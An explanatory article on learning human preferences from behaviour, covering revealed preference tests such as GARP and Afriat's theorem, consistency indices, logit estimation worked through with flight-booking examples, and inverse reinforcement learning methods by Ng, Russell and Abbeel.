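# Inferring human preferences from choices and behaviour: revealed preference, inverse reinforcement learning and added questions

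## What it means to learn preferences from behaviour

Learning preferences from behaviour means working out what people want from what they do. Economists have studied the problem since the 1930s under the name revealed preference, at first with data on purchases. Machine-learning researchers took it up around 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning, often with recordings of people doing tasks that involve many steps, such as driving. The two fields began separately but arrived at much the same mathematics.

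A software assistant might have to book flights for a client who has never said how much they would pay to save an hour of travel. Cheap tickets tend to have long layovers, so the assistant needs an estimate of this amount to rank itineraries. The client may not have a figure in mind, but many of their past bookings involved a choice between saving money and saving time, so those bookings provide some evidence of it.

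The same problem arises wherever someone has recorded decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) mentions labour economists who observe workers choosing between job offers, and health economists who want to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

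Copying past behaviour is simpler than inferring preferences, and it works as long as new choices resemble old ones. A booking assistant could find the past booking most like the present one and book the same way. Rawat and Rust give a case where new choices would differ from old ones. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has hardly varied the rate, so past data can't show the effect of a tax cut. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish buyers want from a car under the existing tax, then computed how buyers with those preferences would act under other taxes. A booking assistant faces a smaller version of this problem when an airline opens a new route.

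### The basic terms

A *preference* is a person's ranking of options or outcomes. For example, the client would rather fly for 12 hours than for 20 at the same price. A *utility function* assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. Only the order of the numbers matters for a ranking, so if the client prefers one flight to another, we could assign them 2 and 1, or 200 and −7. A client who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. Economists have devised tests for this kind of inconsistency. When the options are gambles, such as a cheap ticket with a risky connection, researchers usually assume that the person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers then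 matter as well.

Both fields model sequences of decisions as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. For a traveller halfway through a journey, the state is the airport, the time and the ticket in hand. The actions are to board the next departure or to wait for a direct flight. The transition probabilities, also known as the *dynamics*, describe how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. For example, a tight connection might fail one time in ten. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

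The *reward function* assigns numbers to states or actions, and we assume the person tries to maximise the expected sum of those numbers over time. For the traveller, the reward for each step might be minus the money spent, minus some amount for each hour taken. Most versions also give later rewards less weight, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

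Assuming that utility is a sum of rewards restricts which preferences can be represented. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) describes someone who collects gold coins in a maze with traps. Their utility is the logarithm of the number of coins they have on leaving, or zero if they never get out. The tenth coin adds less utility than the second, and neither adds any if the person stays trapped, so no fixed reward per coin can add up to this person's utility.

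A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. For example, a traveller with under an hour to change planes might rebook with probability 0.8 and run for the gate with probability 0.2. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of a person's states and actions. One might show that the traveller landed in Frankfurt at 14:00, skipped the 15:00 connection and boarded the direct flight at 18:00. Kang points out that the problem is inverse because the record contains no rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and looks for a good policy, while *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward function from demonstrations.

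### Watching, asking, choosing and saying

Evidence about preferences differs in two separate ways, in who picks the situation and in what the person does in it. Sorting the evidence into watching people and asking them conflates the two.

A source is *passive* when the system observes behaviour without deciding what the person sees or is asked. In *active elicitation*, the system selects questions or tasks to learn a preference. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. A *stated preference* is one that the person reports, in a survey answer, a hypothetical choice or a written instruction. Systems learn both revealed and stated preferences from passive sources and through active elicitation.

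| | Revealed | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The client books a $500 flight on an airline's website | The client writes, unprompted, that 15 hours is the limit |
| Active | The assistant shortlists two flights that differ in price and time, and the client buys one | The assistant asks whether the client would pay $200 to save eight hours |

Whether the source is passive or active determines which comparisons the data contain. Suppose the client has only ever flown routes where the cheapest flight was also the fastest. Ten years of those bookings would show almost nothing about how much the client would pay to save an hour, but an assistant that chooses the shortlist can offer a choice between a cheaper flight and a faster one right away. Whether the preference is revealed or stated affects what the person has at stake, because a client can say they would pay $200 more for a faster flight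 without having to spend the money.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat IRL as a kind of preference elicitation, but they do not address how to design questions, because they do not assume that the observer can influence the person's surroundings. Most of the IRL literature does not assume this either.

### From behaviour to preference

The calculation begins with a *prior*: a probability for each candidate preference before any data arrive. It also needs a *behavioural model*, the assumed link from a person's preferences to that person's behaviour, which gives the probability of each thing the person might do under each candidate. Bayes' rule then combines them:

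P(preference | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | preference) × P(preference)

A candidate preference gains probability if the observed behaviour was likely under it, and loses probability otherwise. Economists more often use maximum likelihood, which chooses the preference that makes the observed data most probable. This method needs the same behavioural model but no prior.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir applied Bayes' rule to demonstrations to infer a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis generalised the method, and their derivation shows what counts as evidence. The probability of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of the person's actions, given the states they were in, and the probabilities of the states that followed. If the dynamics are known, the probabilities of the following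 states are the same whatever the person wants, so they cancel. If the client risks a tight connection and misses it, only the decision to risk it is evidence about the client's tastes.

The commonest behavioural model is the *logit choice model*, which machine-learning researchers call *Boltzmann rationality*. A person picks option a with probability

P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(b))

where U is the utility function and the sum runs over every option b on offer. The number β is the *rationality coefficient*, a measure of how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely whatever their utilities, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best one. For a step in a longer sequence, U(a) becomes the expected total reward from taking action a and carrying on from there, which IRL algorithms have to compute. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues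 (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list further uses of the formula, among them direct comparisons that people state and even things they say in ordinary language. The same mathematics can therefore serve all four cells of the table above.

Economists derive the logit formula by supposing that people always choose what they like best, but that the observer can't see part of the utility, such as a friend in the layover city or a dislike of one airline. If the unseen parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the chance that each option has the highest utility is exactly the logit probability, with β equal to one over the scale of those draws. The machine-learning derivation instead supposes that the person gets a bonus for keeping their choices random. Kang proves that with matching units both derivations yield the same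 policy and the same distribution of observed data, so no one can tell them apart from a record of choices.

The interpretation still matters to the client. Economists assume that an odd booking had a good reason that the assistant could not see. AI researchers commonly take the model to represent "noisy" rationality, so the booking may have been a mistake.

The formula is popular largely because it is convenient. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive, but note that the obvious alternative, a normal distribution, gives no simple formula and takes considerable computation. The logit model also implies that the odds between two flights stay the same whatever other flights are on the screen. If a near copy of flight B is added, leaving ten minutes later, the model predicts that it will draw the same proportion of customers from A as from B, though we would expect most of them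 to come from B.

### One booking, worked through

Flight A costs $300 and takes 20 hours, while flight B costs $500 and takes 12 hours. The client's utility is −p − wh, where p is the price in hundreds of dollars, h is the flight time in hours, and w is unknown. The assistant considers w equally likely to be 0.1, which makes saving an hour worth $10, or 0.5, which makes it worth $50. β is 1.

| w | Utility of A | Utility of B | Probability of choosing B |
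|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3 − 2 = −5 | −5 − 1.2 = −6.2 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | −3 − 10 = −13 | −5 − 6 = −11 | 0.88 |

With two options, the probability of choosing B depends only on the utility gap, which is B's utility minus A's, and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). The gap is −1.2 in the upper row and +2 in the lower row.

Now the client books B. By Bayes' rule the probability that w is 0.5 becomes

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.23) = 0.79

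so one observed choice has raised it from 50% to 79%. Had the client booked A, it would have fallen to about 13%.

The probability is only 79% because a client who values an hour at only $10 would still book B nearly one time in four. Both figures depend on β, which the assistant assumed rather than observed. With β = 5, the same booking would raise the probability above 99%, and with β = 0.1, it would reach only 54%.

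The prior also limits what an assistant can infer. A client who values an hour at $25 is indifferent between these two flights and would book each about half the time. An assistant whose prior allows only $10 and $50 can never infer the $25 figure. Given a long record of evenly split bookings, it would grow more and more certain that the figure is $10, because under these assumptions an even split is more likely at $10 than at $50.

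### Where the idea came from

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in a 1938 article. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. Econometricians, who fit economic models to data, later had to account for people choosing differently in the same observed circumstances. Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on random utility did this for single choices, and in 1987 John Rust extended the logit model to sequences of choices by people who look ahead.

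In AI, the problem goes back to *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Two years later, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave three algorithms for extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour. It also identified a difficulty the field still faces, which is that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. Ng and Russell had fairly modest aims, such as teaching machines a skill from examples, but Russell has since proposed a much broader use for the idea. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that people can seldom write down their objectives completely and correctly. A machine's only objective should therefore be to satisfy human preferences, and it should start out uncertain what those preferences are and treat human behaviour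 as the "ultimate source of information" about them. The uncertainty matters when the machine can learn more. If no further evidence could ever arrive, the flight assistant might as well replace its two starting values of w with their average, 0.3, and book B every time. Russell points out that this shortcut is no longer valid once the client's next choice or remark can change the estimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preference satisfaction the objective. They would have an AI system follow norms suited to its social role, even where it could infer a person's preferences well.

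## Testing and estimating preferences from single choices

An assistant that estimates what a client would pay to save an hour has to assume that the client's bookings reflect a stable preference. Economists can check this assumption before they estimate anything. The check is simplest when someone buys goods at listed prices, because we can then work out what else they could have afforded.

### The axioms of revealed preference

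On Monday rice costs $2 a kilo and beans $1, and a shopper buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans, written (4, 2). On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys (2, 4).

| | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (2, 1) | $10, bought | $8 |
| Tuesday, prices (1, 2) | $8 | $10, bought |

On Monday the shopper could have bought (2, 4) and had $2 left for more of both foods. Assuming that more food is better, they must strictly prefer (4, 2) to (2, 4). By the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase means that they strictly prefer (2, 4) to (4, 2), and no ranking allows both.

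In the definitions of Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a purchased bundle is *revealed preferred* to any bundle that would have cost the same or less at the time, and *strictly revealed preferred* to any that would have cost less. The *weak axiom of revealed preference* (WARP) forbids a pair of purchases in which x is revealed preferred to y and y is strictly revealed preferred to x. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids the same contradiction in chains of any length. With only two goods the axioms are equivalent, so it is enough to check pairs. With three goods it isn't, as these purchases show:

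| | Cost of X = (2, 1, 0) | Cost of Y = (0, 2, 1) | Cost of Z = (1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices (2, 1, 2) | $5, bought | $4 | $6 |
| Prices (2, 2, 1) | $6 | $5, bought | $4 |
| Prices (1, 2, 2) | $4 | $6 | $5, bought |

Each pair of purchases satisfies WARP, but the three together violate GARP because X is revealed preferred to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

Both axioms depend on the assumption that the shopper wants more goods. If the shopper could be indifferent between all bundles, a utility function that gives every bundle the same number would explain any purchases.

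### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a strictly increasing utility function satisfies GARP. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) gives a short proof. Utility can't rise at any step along a cycle of revealed preferences, and the last step returns to the starting bundle, so every bundle in the cycle must have the same utility. That would be impossible if one of them had been strictly cheaper than the bundle the shopper bought instead.

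In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the much less obvious converse, that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. ("Concave" means that a half-and-half mix of two bundles has at least the average of their utilities.) GARP is therefore the only restriction that maximising such a function places on the data.

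The proof constructs the function. For each purchase t, we look for a number uₜ, the utility of the bundle, and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra dollar at the time. Writing pₜ for the prices and xₜ for the bundle, the numbers must satisfy Afriat's inequality for every pair of purchases s and t:

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

The bracket is the extra cost of bundle s at the prices of purchase t. If s would have cost $3 more, it can be better than t by at most the value of $3. If it would have cost $3 less, it must be worse by at least that much. Given numbers that satisfy all the inequalities, the utility function is

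U(x) = the minimum over t of uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ)

Any bundle the shopper could have afforded at purchase t cost no more than xₜ, so the formula for t gives it at most uₜ, and the minimum can't be higher than that. The inequalities guarantee that xₜ has a utility of exactly uₜ, so nothing the shopper could have afforded has a higher utility than what they bought.

GARP ensures that the numbers exist. Dziewulski and colleagues sort the purchases into tiers, with the most preferred at the top. Purchases in the top tier get a utility of 0 and a dollar value of 1. For each lower tier, they choose a low enough utility and then high enough dollar values to satisfy the inequalities involving the tiers above. Within a tier, equal utilities satisfy the inequalities because GARP guarantees that the shopper never bought one bundle when another in the tier was strictly cheaper. The Monday and Tuesday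 purchases have no such solution, because the inequalities require (2, 4) to be both worse and better than (4, 2) by at least $2 worth of utility.

If the shopper had instead bought (2, 4) on Monday and (4, 2) on Tuesday, each bundle would have cost $8 on the day and $10 on the other day. Setting both utilities to 0 and both dollar values to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and gives

U(r, b) = the smaller of 2r + b − 8 and r + 2b − 8

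for r kilos of rice and b of beans. Two purchases have thus produced a complete utility function. It is one of many, though. Utilities of 0 and 1 would also satisfy the inequalities, as would 1 and 0, so we can't tell which of the two bundles the shopper likes more. For this reason, Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, recommends estimating the whole set of utility functions that fit, and basing predictions on the set. Krishnamurthy treats Afriat's theorem as a form of inverse reinforcement learning that tests whether someone is maximising anything before estimating what. The test is cheap to run. For N purchases it is a linear program with 2N unknowns and N² inequalities, or 50 unknowns and 625 inequalities for 25 purchases.

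Afriat's theorem assumes that people can buy any fraction of a good, but some goods, such as flights, come only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with two such goods. A shopper buys one unit of the first good for $3 when the second costs $2, and later buys one unit of the second for $3 when the first costs $2. This violates GARP, but if the shopper has only $3 each time, likes the goods equally and has no other use for the spare dollar, neither purchase is a mistake. The problem disappears if the shopper has something divisible to spend the dollar on.

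For choices from a list, such as flights on a screen, we can use Marcel Richter's 1966 congruence axiom, which replaces "affordable" with "on the menu" and again forbids cycles. But to apply it, we need to know every option the person would have been happy to choose from each menu. One booking doesn't show whether the client preferred that flight to all the others or liked another just as much.

### Measuring how inconsistent choices are

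A single slip in years of shopping can violate GARP, so economists also measure how serious the violations are. The most common measure is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI). To calculate it, we shrink every budget to a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent, and count the chosen bundle as revealed preferred only to bundles that fit within the smaller budget. The index is the largest *e* at which no violation remains.

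For the Monday and Tuesday purchases, the index is 0.8. At e = 0.9 each budget is $9, which is still more than the $8 the other bundle costs, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8 each budget is $8, exactly what the other bundle costs, so neither bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other.

This shopper spent $20 on two bundles that would have cost $16, or 20% less, had they bought each one on the other day. But an index of 0.8 doesn't always mean that such a swap would save 20%. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example with the same index in which the swap saves 35%. Calling the extra spending waste also implies some goal that the shopper could have reached for less. That goal can't be utility, because no utility function fits the choices.

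Echenique prefers a more careful interpretation. An index of 0.8 means that, under some utility function, the shopper always needed at least 80% of what they spent to get the utility they got, and that no utility function puts that share above 80% for every purchase. One function that achieves 80% here is the smaller of 2r + b and r + 2b. It gives both bundles a utility of 8, which costs at least $8 at either day's prices, and the shopper spent $10. For well-behaved utility functions, *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) proves that this interpretation is observationally equivalent to one in which the shopper likes each chosen bundle at least as much as anything costing up to 80% of the budget.

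Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, describe three alternatives to the CCEI. The four measures give quite different numbers for the same two purchases:

| Measure | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cost efficiency index | Fraction to which budgets must shrink to remove all violations | 0.8 |
| Houtman-Maks index | Largest share of the purchases that satisfies GARP | 0.5 |
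| Money pump index | Share of spending that a trader could extract by exploiting the violations | 0.2 |
| Minimum cost index | Cost of the cheapest set of revealed preferences to ignore so that no cycle remains, as a share of spending | 0.1 |

In the money pump, a trader buys (2, 4) on Monday and (4, 2) on Tuesday, for $8 each. The trader then sells each bundle to the shopper for $10, its cost at the prices when the shopper chose it, and makes $4 on sales of $20.

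Ranking people by their CCEI can be misleading. Echenique imagines Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice acts on one of them in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between them. Bob is much less stable, but both score 0.8, because the index reflects how bad the worst conflict is, not how often it happens. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes such tests for AI systems and notes that the CCEI can also equal 1 even though the data violate GARP, when another bundle would have cost exactly as much as the one bought. The money pump index is positive exactly when GARP fails, but it can jump after a tiny change in what someone buys.

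### Could random choices pass?

Passing the test means little if almost anyone would pass. If prices never change and the shopper just has more to spend each week, no violation is possible as long as they spend it all. Even the Monday and Tuesday budgets make a weak test. A shopper who spends $10 each day and picks a random point on each budget line violates GARP only by buying more than 3⅓ kilos of rice on Monday and more than 3⅓ kilos of beans on Tuesday. Each has a probability of one third, so both happen one time in nine, and the random shopper passes the other eight times.

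The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects behaviour that doesn't come from maximising utility. The usual benchmark for such behaviour is a consumer who chooses at random. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces this benchmark to Gary Becker, who considered such consumers in 1962, and to Stephen Bronars, who examined in 1987 how often tests would catch them. Against random choice, the two-day test has a power of 11%.

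More choices make it much easier to distinguish consistent preferences from random choice, provided that the budgets cross. In an experiment in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), random choices had a 6% or 9% chance of passing each of several WARP-type checks on pairs of decisions, but only a 0.05% chance of passing all of them.

Economists sometimes compare tests by their *predictive success*, which is the share of people who pass minus the share of random choosers who would. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) attributes this measure to Selten and to Beatty and Crawford. Even if every real shopper passed the two-day test, its predictive success would be only 0.11.

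Random choice is a rather easy benchmark to beat, since few people pick at random from the bundles on their budget line. A test with high power against random choice may still fail to detect a shopper who follows a crude habit, such as always spending half the money on each good, because that habit satisfies GARP.

### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a large experiment of this kind with 1,182 adults from an online panel that represents Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red account, knowing that only one would pay out and that both were equally likely. The computer set the exchange rate by drawing a new budget line at random each round. For instance, someone might choose between 20 blue points with 41 red, and 55.4 blue with 17.6 red. At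 the end, the computer paid out one round at €0.25 a point.

The participants were far from perfectly consistent, but much more consistent than chance. Choi and colleagues compared them with 25,000 simulated people who chose at random:

| | Participants | Random choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCEI | 0.881 | 0.659 |
| CCEI above 0.925 | More than half | About 5% |
| No violations of GARP | 22.8% | None |

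The predictive success of the exact test was therefore about 0.23, twice the best possible score for the two-day test, even though more than three quarters of participants failed the exact test. With the standard relaxed to a CCEI of 0.95, as the economist Hal Varian suggested, 45.2% pass, though any cutoff is arbitrary.

Consistency also varied with age and education. The average was 0.920 for people under 35 and 0.843 for those aged 65 and over. Households whose finances were managed by someone one standard deviation more consistent had 15 to 19% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the experiment measures a general ability to make decisions.

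Chen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that. They had two years of supermarket records for 1,055 shoppers in southern China, and gave the same people 22 choices much like those in the Dutch experiment. Consistency in the experiment was uncorrelated with consistency in buying meat and vegetables on all four measures they used. Another 302 people made choices about risk, sharing with others and food, and their scores on these tasks were moderately correlated. Supermarket choices were also more random, and their consistency varied with the season, discounts and the time of day. The wealth result may still be right, since managing money resembles the experimental task more than buying vegetables does. But an assistant can't infer much about how consistently a client buys groceries from how consistently they choose flights.

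Consistent choices can also be bad. Someone who always puts every point in the blue account satisfies GARP, even though they often pick the more expensive of two accounts that are equally likely to pay. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts and prices swapped, and tested the combined data. Because the odds were equal, a sensible participant should have been consistent across both sets, but the mean CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733 in the combined data.

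### Estimating a utility function

Most participants in the Dutch experiment violated GARP, so no increasing utility function fits their choices exactly. To estimate one anyway, economists need a model that allows for departures from it. In the *random utility model*, as Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*, set it out, a person picks the option with the highest value of

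uⱼ = vⱼ + εⱼ

where vⱼ depends on features of option j that the analyst has recorded, such as price, and εⱼ covers everything else. If the εⱼ are independent Gumbel draws, this is the logit model, which economists usually fit by maximum likelihood.

We can apply this to the client whose utility for a flight is −p − wh, with the price p in hundreds of dollars and the time h in hours. The assistant doesn't have to assume a value for the rationality coefficient β, because with enough bookings it can estimate β as well as w. Say the client has chosen ten times between a slow flight and one that costs $200 more and saves eight hours, and took the faster flight seven times. In ten other choices the faster flight cost $300 more for the same saving, and the client took it four times. The log-likelihood is

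7 ln P₂₀₀ + 3 ln(1 − P₂₀₀) + 4 ln P₃₀₀ + 6 ln(1 − P₃₀₀)

where P₂₀₀ and P₃₀₀ are the logit probabilities of taking the faster flight. With two parameters and two kinds of choice, the best fit matches the observed shares exactly, so P₂₀₀ = 0.7 and P₃₀₀ = 0.4. Taking the log odds of each gives

β(8w − 2) = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

β(8w − 3) = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41

Subtracting one equation from the other gives β = 1.25, and then w = 0.33, so an hour is worth about $33. This fits the client's choices, since they usually accepted an offer to save time at $25 an hour and usually declined one at $37.50. The estimate of w is steadier than the estimate of β. If the client had taken the $200 upgrade six times instead of seven, the value of an hour would fall only to $31, but β would fall by about a third, to 0.81.

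The assistant needs both kinds of choice. With the $200 choices alone, it would have one equation and two unknowns. An hour would be worth $36 if β were 1, and $131 if β were 0.1.

Even with unlimited bookings of every kind, we can't separate the scale of utility from the amount of noise. If we write the client's utility as −ap − bh, with noise of scale s, multiplying a, b and s by the same number changes no choice, so the bookings determine only the ratios a/s and b/s, here 1.25 and 0.42. A client who cares twice as much about both money and time, but whose unseen influences are also twice as strong, would book the same flights. If one client's estimated coefficient on flight time is double another's, that client may care more about time or may just be more predictable. The noise scale s cancels when we divide b/s by a/s to get b/a, which is the $33 an hour. Helveston and colleagues therefore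 prefer to estimate such ratios directly, in units of money, when they compare models of different datasets.

### Hidden quality and missing options

The $33 estimate also depends on the assistant having recorded what mattered to the client. A missed feature mostly adds noise if it is unrelated to price and time, but it does more harm if it is correlated with price. Helveston and colleagues give the example of car styling, which matters to buyers but is hard to record in a dataset. Manufacturers charge more for stylish cars, and people buy them partly for the style, so an analyst who sees the price but not the styling will underestimate how much buyers dislike paying more.

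The same error can arise with flights. Suppose the $300 upgrades came with a better seat, which the client values at $50 and the assistant hasn't recorded. The client would treat them like $250 upgrades without the seat, and take them about 55% of the time instead of 40%. The extra $100 in price would then seem to have little effect on the client's choices. The assistant would estimate β at 0.63, half the true figure, and the value of an hour at $42 instead of $33, and more bookings would make it more confident in these wrong estimates.

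Economists call this problem *endogeneity*. They have developed several corrections, but Helveston and colleagues report that these are often inefficient, and that some researchers think they create more problems than they solve. A survey avoids the problem because the analyst decides every feature that respondents see. However, people may choose differently in a hypothetical question than when they spend real money.

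The assistant can also be wrong about which options the client had. If the search page showed the faster flight only half the time, the client would take the $200 upgrade in 35% of searches and the $300 upgrade in 20%. An assistant that assumed the flight was always shown would count the searches where it was missing as refusals, and would estimate that the client values an hour at $15, less than half the true figure. A booking assistant can record what it showed, but it won't know how far down the page the client read.

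Tests of the axioms are open to the same mistake, because they count a bundle as rejected whenever the shopper could have afforded it. If the shop ran short of beans on Monday, the shopper never rejected (2, 4), so there was no contradiction. Tests can also use the wrong prices. Chen and colleagues mention earlier studies that assumed every customer paid the same price for an item. To reduce such errors, Chen and colleagues built a separate price series for each customer from that customer's purchases.

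### The polite guest

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that sensible choices can break the axioms even when the analyst has recorded every option correctly. In one of Sen's examples, a host passes a fruit basket to a guest who would like an apple. The guest politely takes nothing if only one apple is left, but takes an apple if there are two. The guest isn't confused, but these choices contradict each other under the axioms, because the guest chose taking nothing over taking an apple from the smaller menu and did the reverse with the larger one. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without knowing something about what the person is trying to do.

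The usual reply is that the analyst has described the options too crudely. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, because it leaves none for anyone else. The guest can consistently rank taking one of two apples above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple. Choi and colleagues make a similar point about GARP. If utility also depends on a factor the analyst hasn't recorded, such as a reference point, choices still satisfy GARP when that factor stays fixed, but may violate it when the factor changes between choices.

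This reply is fair to the guest, but it weakens the test. Choices can contradict each other only if some options come up more than once. If we treat an option as new whenever its menu changes, then (4, 2) on Monday and (4, 2) on Tuesday are different options, so no purchases can violate an axiom and even people who choose at random would pass.

A compromise is to name in advance the features of a menu that may matter, such as whether an apple is the last one, and to compare only choices from menus that match on those features. This leaves fewer comparisons. The 25 rounds of the Dutch experiment give 300 pairs of choices, but only 144 pairs remain if a yes-or-no feature splits the rounds into groups of 12 and 13. Each further feature makes the groups smaller, so the analyst has to recalculate the power of the test.

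Adding a feature to the model means estimating only one more coefficient. The analyst could add a penalty for taking the last apple, and estimate it if the guest has faced baskets with one apple and baskets with several often enough. But the analyst has to think of including politeness. If it is left out, it becomes another hidden quality, and a guest who keeps leaving the last apple will look like one who doesn't care for apples.

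## Recovering a reward function from sequences of actions

A driver choosing between two routes is like a client choosing between two flights, except that the driver chooses one junction at a time. The sequence matters because people often take an action for what it leads to. For example, a driver may turn away from their destination to reach the motorway. If we fitted a logit model to that turn alone and recorded only the features of the next street, we would conclude that the driver prefers to travel away from their destination.

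To interpret an action, we therefore need its expected total reward. This total depends on the reward function we are trying to find, so for each candidate we have to work out how someone with those preferences would plan the whole trip. Most of the computation in IRL goes into this planning. We also can't list and compare every possible trip, because with three exits at each of 20 junctions there are about 3.5 billion paths.

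### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell make the strong assumption that the person's policy is optimal and that we know what the person would do in every state. When the dynamics are also known, the task is to find the reward functions under which no other policy would do better.

Suppose a taxi driver spends each hour either at the airport or in town, can move freely between them, and always chooses the airport. With a discount factor γ, the long-run value of being at the airport is R(airport)/(1 − γ). The value of being in town is R(town) + γR(airport)/(1 − γ), because the driver would go back to the airport after an hour. The difference between the two values is R(airport) − R(town), so always choosing the airport is optimal whenever an hour there has at least as high a reward as an hour in town.

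For any finite set of states, the condition is

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every state s and action a, where π(s) is the action the person takes, V(s′) is the long-run value of the next state under the person's policy, and both sums run over next states. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture notes, derives it from the rule that an optimal policy always picks the action with the highest expected total. The reward for the present state drops out because it is the same whatever the person does next. Once the policy is fixed, V is a linear function of the rewards, so these are linear inequalities and a linear program can solve them.

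A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, since every policy is then optimal. To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell maximise the gap between the person's action and the next best one, added up over all states. They also keep every reward within a fixed limit, and subtract a penalty of λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute sizes, which favours reward functions that are mostly zero. With a limit of 1, the objective for the taxi driver is

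2(R(airport) − R(town)) − λ(|R(airport)| + |R(town)|)

If λ is below 2, the solution is 1 for the airport and −1 for town. If λ is above 2, it is zero for both. The driver's behaviour determines only which place gets the higher number, and the analyst's limit and penalty determine the rest.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis point out two other drawbacks. The method needs a good estimate of the whole policy, which is hard to get if the person rarely visits some states. In some decision processes there is also no gap to maximise, because every action has an equally good alternative. Ng and Russell did give a version for sampled trajectories, which are the more common case with human data, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe it as an important first step but not very practical.

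A more basic problem is that people are inconsistent. If someone takes the slower of two otherwise identical roads even once, their behaviour can be optimal only if they place no value on saving time.

### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set themselves the easier task of finding a policy that does as well as the expert's under the expert's own reward function, whether or not they recovered that function. Their example was highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and many other things. They could drive competently, but did not believe they could write down how much weight each of these should get.

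They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of recorded *features*, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the discounted totals it produces on average:

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

The policy's expected total reward is then w·μ(π). If a learner's trips have the same feature expectations as the expert's, both earn the same expected total under any weights, including the expert's unknown ones.

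The algorithm searches for such a policy in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a combined length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

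When the search ends, some mixture of the listed policies comes within the tolerance of the expert. The learner follows a mixture by picking one policy at random before each trip and using it throughout. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows only a little faster than the number of features, and they also prove how many demonstrations are enough. With two features and γ = 0.9, about 1,750 demonstrations guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the learner falls short of the expert by at most a tenth of the largest possible total reward. If the features omit something the expert cares about, the shortfall grows in proportion to how much the expert cares about it.

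Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may not recover the true reward function. This is acceptable when a robot will drive on the same roads as the expert, but not when the goal is to predict what the expert would do on different roads.

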